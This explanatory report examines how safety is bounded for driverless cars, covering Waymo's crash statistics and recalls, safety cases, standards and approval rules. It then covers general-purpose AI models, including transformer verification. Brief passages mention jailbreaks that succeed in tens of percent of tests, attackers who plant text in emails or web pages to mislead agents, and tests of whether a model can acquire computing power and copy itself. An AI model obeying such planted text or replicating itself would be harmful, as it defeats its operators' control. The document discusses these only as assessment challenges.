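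Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Over the 67 million miles in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in 20,000 chance of having none. Over the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and the same fleet would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta figure is therefore compatible with no improvement in serious crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in Atlanta for injuries and airbag deployments, which are more common.

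### Finding comparable human drivers

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo's analysts match it to the fleet in several ways.

To account for location, they use only the counties where Waymo operates and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Human drivers' injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so comparing the fleet with a national average would overstate its safety in Phoenix and understate it in San Francisco.

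They also match the type of road and vehicle. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate comparison.

Severity is harder to match, because US rules require Waymo to report even a scratch. The analysts therefore focus on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the analysts raise the human injury rate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They do not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, so human drivers probably look somewhat better than they are.

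Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the national rate can also mislead if the two count different things. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

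Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so researchers still cannot adjust for time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record contains no evidence about driving in snow.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. At RAND's rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if no crash involving a Waymo had killed anyone, this distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that RAND requires.

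The most severe category includes deaths, so its three crashes give a rough upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes. At 95% confidence, three crashes in 271 million miles imply a rate of at most 2.9 per 100 million miles. The bound assumes that the count is complete, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain a police report. RAND's figure is not strictly comparable, because it counts people killed rather than crashes and covers all roads, including freeways. Still, a bound of 2.9 is clearly too high to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

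As supporting evidence, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software doesn't make the mistakes that most often kill people. The simulations don't test for mistakes that a human driver wouldn't make, because every scenario began with a human error.

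### Objections to the comparison

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo accounts for this by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas, and it claims to be safer only there. The comparison does not show that the 82% figure holds on country roads.

A stronger complaint is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can compare itself with drivers of newer cars, who make fewer insurance claims than average. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.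 If careful drivers had half the average driver's rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so they carry fewer people who could be injured. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with inflated airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Outsiders can check much of it, because the company provides files with the distance driven in each area and the federal report number of each crash. No single objection seems large enough to account for a reduction of four-fifths on city streets. It is still unclear whether the result holds for other roads and later software.

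### Into a closed lane

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026) and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide the same day.

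NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes earlier cases of the same mistake. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

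*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to a crash count. They also happened on freeways, which the published comparison excludes. Even if freeways were included, an average over all driving would hide the problem, because a car might pass an active closure only once in many thousands of miles. A high chance of failure there would barely change the overall crash rate until somebody died. The relevant measure for road workers is how often a car enters a closed lane per closure it meets. Police crash records provide no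 human benchmark for this because they don't include drivers who stray among the cones and leave again without crashing.

The incidents also cast doubt on the assumption that failures are independent. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May because they ran the same software in the same place. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent. If a shared fault can cause several crashes at once, those intervals are too narrow, particularly for rare and severe outcomes.

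Other recalls follow a similar pattern, with a rare situation that contributes little to an average:

- Waymo's second recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had collided after following an officer's directions, when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.
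- On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- Cars that had stopped for a school bus might set off again while its red lights were still flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes. In November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

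A recall doesn't contradict the statistics. Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle closed lanes badly.

### A system that keeps changing

Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases, and the fleet now includes two generations of its driving system.

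Waymo combines data from its software releases because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. It notes that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooled data can show how the service has affected safety so far, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of the software used on future rides.

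Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, at 220 million (reported in June; Waymo, 2026), and at 271 million. These matching figures are not strong evidence of stability, because a cumulative figure responds slowly to recent changes. If the injury rate had doubled during the last 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have slipped only from 82% to 79%. Engineers who want to detect a bad update need the rate for recent miles, which has a wider interval because it is based on fewer crashes.

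Waymo's injury-crash rate also varies by city, from 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.86 in Los Angeles, a gap somewhat larger than chance alone would usually produce. Human rates vary even more, so the reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is clearly lower than the human rate in all five cities, which gives some reason to expect a reduction in a sixth city with similar streets, but not to predict its size.

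Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this problem. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, which is enough to claim the human rate there with the 90% prior. The company now wants to make the same claim in city B. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for the car than A:

- With complete certainty, the miles from A count in full and B requires no further driving.
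- With 99% confidence, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in B.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million required in A, although the assessor seems to know more in B. The assessor could rely on 90% confidence that the car had met its goal in A, but starts in B with only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in A can even make it harder to gain confidence in B, because an extremely good record in A also fits the possibility that A is exceptionally easy and B is not.

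The same calculation applies if A and B are two software versions, and the June update shows why the initial confidence matters. Waymo had changed the software to recognise construction zones, so its engineers had good reason to expect an improvement, yet cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Driving on city streets is also poor evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and a driver who meets a closure has less time and fewer places to stop. An assessor only 80% sure that freeways were no worse than city streets would have asked for a long separate record before letting the cars carry passengers there.

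Developers sometimes point to a different trend, the falling number of times a human test driver has to take over. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found such figures useful for planning tests but unsuitable as evidence of safety. As the software improves, test drivers may come to trust it and intervene too late or not at all. Judging a company by this number also rewards it for discouraging interventions.

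### Data that nobody outside can check

People can dispute Waymo's benchmark because the company publishes the data behind it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving would be hard to compare with a driverless fleet even if all the data were public. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road constantly, so its record reflects the combined performance of the car and an attentive driver.

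The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved the system in April 2026 and has since argued for its adoption across the European Union. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW refuses to explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it found the system safe. RDW told them that publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024.

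Reuters had earlier found that Tesla's published US safety statistics were highly exaggerated, and that the company had sent inflated figures to several European regulators, including the Dutch authority, RDW. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures and had run its own extensive tests on closed tracks and public roads, but it did not specify how it had measured performance or safety.

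RDW's tests may have been thorough, but outsiders cannot work out what bound they support, or whether RDW compared like with like, without knowing the measure, the pass mark, the test conditions and the number of failures. European specialists in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much. A manufacturer may have a fair claim to keep its source code or sensor designs secret, but crash counts, distances and test criteria reveal much less about how a system works. Waymo, which competes in the same industry, publishes crash counts and distances for its own fleet.

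## Safety cases and approval rules

An approval authority must decide whether to allow a driverless car on the road before the car has a long crash record, when no single kind of evidence is enough. Proofs leave out perception errors, such as cameras missing a lorry, simulated results depend on the simulator, and test drives are too short to bound the death rate. A safety case uses each kind of evidence where it is strongest and records what remains unproved.

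HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, says a safety case would contain evidence on the vehicle and its intended use, hazard analysis, test results and safety management. It would also need a safety argument explaining why all this evidence together supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Engineers usually build the argument as a tree, with one claim at the top and narrower claims below it, each supported by evidence.

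### A short safety case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants approval for driverless taxis. Its top claim is that release 4.2 hits and injures somebody at most once per million kilometres, on mapped city streets with limits up to 50 km/h and rain up to 5 mm an hour. The engineers divide this claim by hazard and set a limit for each:

| Hazard | Main evidence | Injury crashes per million km, at most |
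|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes harder than the proof assumes | Proof and recorded traffic | 0.10 |
| The taxi fails to detect the vehicle ahead | Recorded drives | 0.20 |
| A pedestrian steps into the road | Simulation, checked on a track | 0.21 |
| The taxi does not notice that the rain exceeds its limit | Sensor tests and weather records | 0.10 |
| Brakes, steering or computers fail | Analysis of hardware faults | 0.01 |
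| Total | | 0.62 |

The proof shows that the taxi never hits the vehicle ahead, provided the taxi detects that vehicle correctly and the vehicle brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The engineers then have to bound how often either condition fails. If no vehicle brakes harder than that in 50 million kilometres of recorded traffic, such braking happens less than 0.1 times per million kilometres, at 99% confidence. (At this confidence level, the zero-failure rule uses 4.6 instead of 3.) If the taxi misses no vehicle in a further 25 million kilometres of recordings, missed detections happen less than 0.2 times per million kilometres, at the same confidence. The engineers pessimistically count every event of either kind as an injury crash.

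They divide the pedestrian hazard again, by parts of the operational design domain (ODD). Simulation gives limits of 0.1 injury crashes per million kilometres in dry daylight, 0.4 in dry darkness and 0.6 in rain. The service does 70%, 20% and 10% of its driving in these conditions, so the overall limit is 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.21. If the company later moves to evening work, with shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, the overall limit rises to 0.35 with no change to the car.

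For the rain limit, weather records show that the taxis meet heavier rain 5 times per million kilometres, and sensor tests show that the taxis fail to detect it one time in 50. If each of the four statistical limits has 99% confidence, all four hold at once with at least 96% confidence.

The company has also driven a million kilometres with supervising drivers and no injury crash. By the zero-failure rule, this gives an upper bound of 3 injury crashes per million kilometres, which is three times the limit in the top claim, and the supervisors may have prevented some crashes. The case therefore depends on the hazard table before launch. After launch, 5 million driverless kilometres with a single injury crash would give an upper bound of 0.95 per million kilometres at 95% confidence. That would support the top claim directly and would also account for hazards missing from the table.

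The safety case still depends on several assumptions. The table omits cyclists, turns across traffic and many other hazards, which must all fit within the remaining 0.38. The simulated pedestrians must behave like real ones and look like them to the cameras at night. The recorded traffic must resemble the traffic on the taxis' streets. A careful company makes someone responsible for each assumption and chooses a measurement that would show if it were wrong.

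### Bias and false precision

In 2006 a fire brought down a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that caused the fire.

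Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. For the taxis, they might look for pedestrians that the simulator can't represent, such as someone kneeling in the road to repair a bicycle.

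The 96% in the example could also mislead, because it accounts for sampling error but not for a faulty simulator or an incomplete list of hazards. An assessor might be 90% sure of the simulator and 90% sure of the list, and multiply the three numbers to get 78%. But nobody has measured either 90%, and the multiplication is correct only if the three doubts are independent. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed more sophisticated calculations and showed that they could also give implausible results. The conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues also starts from a number that an assessor has to justify.

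Many safety engineers therefore prefer to write down each reason the argument might fail, called a defeater, and what they did about it. An outside assessor can then add defeaters that the company missed. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, considers this outside check essential. In comments to the US regulator NHTSA, it warned that safety cases might otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

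### What the main standards ask for

Of the four standards developers most often cite, only ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for failures, and it does so only for hardware. The other three mainly specify processes.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers assign each hazard a level from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car has nobody to take over, which pushes many hazards towards D. The target for random hardware failures at level D is fewer than one in 100 million hours. At 20 km/h, a million kilometres takes 50,000 hours, so a function that meets this target would fail fewer than 0.0005 times on average over that distance. Twenty such functions would account for the 0.01 in the taxi example.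 For software, the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing, but no failure rate.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm without a fault, such as when a car enters a closed lane because its designers never trained it to recognise that arrangement of cones. Engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and test widely to find unknown ones. The manufacturer has to state how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing would show that the risk is within that limit.

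UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case must address. A developer who thinks an item doesn't apply has to explain why. The standard also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case's assumptions still hold in service. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test.

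ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the approach of the other two ISO standards to machine learning. Developers specify what the training data must cover, such as pedestrians in darkness, and check both the data and the trained network against those requirements. They then argue that the network's remaining errors are acceptable for its function in the vehicle. A single accuracy threshold for all networks would make little sense, because missing a pedestrian is far more serious than misreading a parking sign.

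A company can follow all four standards and still produce a car that crashes too often, if it chose a lenient limit or its evidence was wrong. Compliance is good evidence about how the engineers worked, but an authority also has to judge the car itself. Older cars may not have been designed to the newest guidance. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, a guide for Level 3 and 4 systems, exempts any system already in use or under development when the guide appeared.

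### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition of approvals.

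Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. That seems unlikely, because every party that took part in the June vote supported it.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the British government's own rules, quotes the required safety level. "As a general concept", the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance figure.

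Manufacturers therefore have to turn the human standard into something testable. Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them choose the method and explain it. One option is a reference driver. For example, a manufacturer might decide that a competent and careful driver reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², and so needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It could then show that, at that speed, its car avoids every pedestrian who steps out at least 30 metres ahead. Another option is a list of behaviours, such as slowing down beside parked cars or giving cyclists enough room.

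Neither option produces a crash rate. A car could match the reference driver in every emergency but get into emergencies more often, perhaps because it brakes unexpectedly. Two manufacturers could also meet the same requirement with very different reference drivers. Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general idea but wants objective criteria, so a regulator can check the claim.

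Britain considered two alternatives, as the Department for Transport recounts. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver.

When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the safety standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% disagreed. Some critics thought this standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents to a later consultation said that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, but nobody has measured the crash rate of careful drivers either. In public workshops, people found it natural to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours rather than a statistic.

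### Duties before and after approval

The United Nations rules set no numerical pass mark, so they depend heavily on how manufacturers collect and report evidence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative acknowledged in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria.

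Testing must combine simulation, track tests and real-road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible, and can use the new ISO standard on virtual testing to support this. Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, deciding who must deal with them and checking that the solutions work. An audit might reveal that nobody is responsible for tracking how often taxis encounter heavy rain, but it can't show that the limit of 0.1 in the safety case is correct.

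After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and regular reports on wider trends. The vehicles must record and store safety-relevant data so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

Crashes are too rare to be the only warning. European Commission researchers, whose work GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, tested whether distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision could be earlier indicators, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a randomly chosen crash and stretch of normal driving, the distance measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. This is promising, but it shows only that the measure distinguishes a crash from normal driving when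 one happens. A regulator would also need to know whether fleets that more often drive close to the vehicle ahead go on to have more crashes.

Parts of the framework are unfinished. The accompanying guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the rules take effect. Some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, according to a British paper from September 2026. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. A safety case like the taxi company's would be hard to write for such a car because it relies on separate evidence for detecting vehicles and for keeping a distance from them. A new working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

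### European and American approval

Since 2022, European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has required a national authority to examine an automated driving system before the manufacturer may sell it. As adopted, the regulation covered fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. According to the recitals, automated driving is so complex that tests are not enough, and manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

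A note in the European regulation's annexes gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, while the United Nations rules suggest no number. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years with 1,000 vehicles running day and night. A manufacturer seeking its first approval can't supply that record, so the rate serves as a goal for the safety argument rather than a requirement to be proven by road testing.

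In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. The vote for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not by itself change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, but may decline if it gives its reason in writing.

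In late 2026 NHTSA was addressing safety cases through voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July the agency opened a year-long public consultation on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management and road works. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's study of how 81 existing federal standards apply to unusual designs such as automated vehicles. The study may make it easier to certify a car without conventional controls, but it doesn't establish how well the software drives.

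NHTSA also wanted to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years with lighter requirements. Consumer Reports had asked for more detail, including the distance driven with the system switched on and whether the car was outside its ODD.

### An experiment on public roads

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how automated driving systems will behave. He finds that, because regulators cannot fully inspect a system under Regulation 2022/1426, they restrict where it may drive, test its overall behaviour in chosen scenarios instead of examining each component, and move part of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale. In his view, this makes the public subjects of an experiment that never ends, while regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology.

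The description is largely right, since some of the evidence has to come from running the cars on roads that other people use. The regulators' best reply is that waiting also harms people. The Department for Transport expects stricter requirements to delay the benefits of safer driving, and Waymo's record on city streets suggests that those benefits can be large. *Closing the Gaps*, a report on such systems by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, also treats some uncertainty as unavoidable and proposes criteria for both the initial release and continued operation.

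Staged release can limit the harm from an unsafe system. Suppose human drivers have 3 police-recorded crashes per million kilometres and a new fleet of driverless taxis has 6, but nobody knows the fleet's rate yet. The regulator first allows 2 million kilometres and will stop the service if there are 10 or more crashes. Over that distance, the taxis would have about 12 crashes, compared with 6 for human drivers, and the rule would stop them about three times in four. It would stop a fleet as safe as human drivers only about one time in 12. If the regulator had allowed 100 million kilometres at once, the unsafe fleet would have caused about 300 extra crashes.

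The calculation works because the regulator limited the distance and chose the stopping rule beforehand. Without a distance limit or a stopping rule, monitoring might only record the harm. Britain's planned system partly addresses this with an annual review of the whole fleet's performance and powers to impose sanctions. Even so, a stage of 2 million kilometres would provide almost no information about deaths.

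A good average also doesn't show who bears the risk. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a net comparison with human drivers isn't enough to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Crashes could fall overall while the danger rises for road workers, who never agreed to take part. These workers have a strong claim to see the results, but the Dutch authority keeps the results of its tests of Tesla's driver-assistance system secret. Eriksson's objection is therefore strongest where the regulator keeps the data secret or has set no limit at which the cars must stop.

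## Why these bounds are hard to obtain for large general-purpose models

A driverless taxi performs one task, so its engineers can start a safety case by listing what might go wrong on the road. A general-purpose model is a large model that people use for many tasks its developer did not list in advance. The best-known examples are large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When engineers connect a language model to tools such as a web browser or an email account, it becomes an agent, which acts on its surroundings as a car's controller does.

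Suppose a company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its office agent reveals confidential information to an outsider in at most one task per million. This claim has the same form as one about crashes per million kilometres, but all five parts of the bound present difficulties.

### The system and its conditions

The system version includes the model and everything else that affects the agent's behaviour, such as the company's written instructions, the tools and the documents the agent can open. By the zero-failure rule, the claim needs about 3 million test tasks without a leak, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever its supplier replaces the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on the decision to deploy a product and examined later updates less closely. General-purpose models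 change much faster than that practice allows for, and users can adapt them after release.

The operating conditions of a general-purpose model are hard to define. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that without a defined operating envelope, the risks of such a model are intractable to assess because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares the problem to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She thinks it is unproductive to begin by evaluating a model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in 2026.

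Her remedy is to define an operational design domain (ODD) for each application. The ODD records the field of use, the people involved, the interfaces through which the system takes in data and acts, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors then look for hazards within that domain and rate each by severity and likelihood. A model used in both medicine and journalism needs two assessments, even for a hazard common to both.

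This makes the assessment manageable, but it does not yet produce a bound. Software cannot check a boundary like "human health" the way it can check a rainfall limit. The likelihoods are also rough. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the chance that a language model produces harmfully biased text is between one in 1,000 and one in 10, and she leaves better estimates to future research.

Even in a narrow domain, an agent encounters text written by other people. A proof about following distance can assume that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 10 m/s², because tyres and roads limit braking. Nothing comparable limits what an email or web page may contain, and an attacker can write one to mislead the agent.

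### What counts as harm

A program can check for a collision by testing whether two shapes overlap. But whether text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the same table of drug doses may help a nurse and endanger a teenager.

A model can do what its developer intended and still be unsafe. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system causes when it works exactly as specified.

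McDermid and colleagues distinguish downstream safety, which engineers judge in a context of use, from upstream safety, which developers judge on the model alone. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Developers working upstream test for general capabilities, such as whether a model can acquire computing power and run more copies of itself. That ability could support many kinds of harm or help in a search for signs of cancer, so in the downstream view, nobody can assess the risk until they know the application.

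Assessing a part without knowing its use is hard even for simple machines. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric car motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, or motors only at the rear, and the assessor has to analyse every arrangement. They suggest that upstream tests could at least identify general kinds of failure for downstream engineers to look for. An engineer who knows that a model performs badly on unfamiliar data could check whether the differences between French and German road signs would cause a car to make errors. Systematically connecting general kinds of failure to specific uses is still a research problem.

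McDermid and colleagues point out that the acceptable failure rate also depends on the use. They cite tests in which tens of percent of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded, while safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem does little damage, but one that produces working instructions for a biological weapon might be unacceptable at any rate a test could measure.

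The remaining part of a bound is the strength of the claim, and here both proof and sampling run into difficulties.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Many verifiers rely on the fact that a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula once the set of active neurons is fixed. Marzari and colleagues point out that this does not hold for transformers, the networks behind most large language models, because they use a calculation called attention.

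For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. (It also divides by a constant.) The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights,

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

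which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values with these weights.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers, identifies the products in self-attention as a new obstacle because a change in the input affects both factors at once. For example, if a single input x lies between −1 and 1, and the query is q = x and the key is k = −x, their product is −x², which never exceeds 0. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, while the 2020 method uses the linear bound qk ≤ q − k + 1, which here equals 2x + 1 and reaches 3.

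In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) add the mirror-image bound qk ≤ k − q + 1 and search for the best weighted average of the two bounds. In this example the best is an equal average, which still gives 1. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives the correct answer because q and k then have opposite signs throughout each half. In general, splitting a range only reduces the error from a product, whereas splitting on a ReLU neuron removes that neuron's error completely.

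Softmax links every token to every other, because raising one score lowers all the other weights. Suppose a verifier computes that w₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, w₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and w₃ between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow w₂ to equal w₁. But the weights add up to 1, and w₁ and w₃ total at least 0.6, so w₂ is at most 0.4 and must be less than w₁.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact worst case when each score has its own range. In a test on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5% with 8 and none with 32. Part of this decline reflects lower robustness, since the average safety margin under the strongest attack also fell, from about 0.25 to 0.07. The rest comes from loose bounds. The paper proves that no method can do better using only separate ranges, so tighter bounds require tracking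 how the scores vary together.

### Depth and size

Each layer adds error to the bounds it receives. Liu and colleagues tested small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing one word's numerical encoding to vary. On one set of reviews, their more precise method took an average of 6 seconds to find the largest change it could certify for a one-layer model and 16 minutes for a six-layer model.

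Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that bounds passed from layer to layer certified nothing by the third layer of a small test model. Their alternative treats all the preceding layers as one function, approximates it by a linear formula near the input and adds an allowance for the error. They applied it to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and checked whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same under small disturbances:

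| Model and layer | Certified | Unchanged under attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 seconds |

GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but checking its second layer took over 100 times as long, even with disturbances half the size.

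Zhang and colleagues also checked the whole of GPT-2 small. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that its most likely next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates. When they included the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, they could certify only 20 of the 50. For everything beyond the first layer, they estimated the error allowance from random samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 cases, but because the allowance is an estimate, the results are strong evidence rather than strict proofs.

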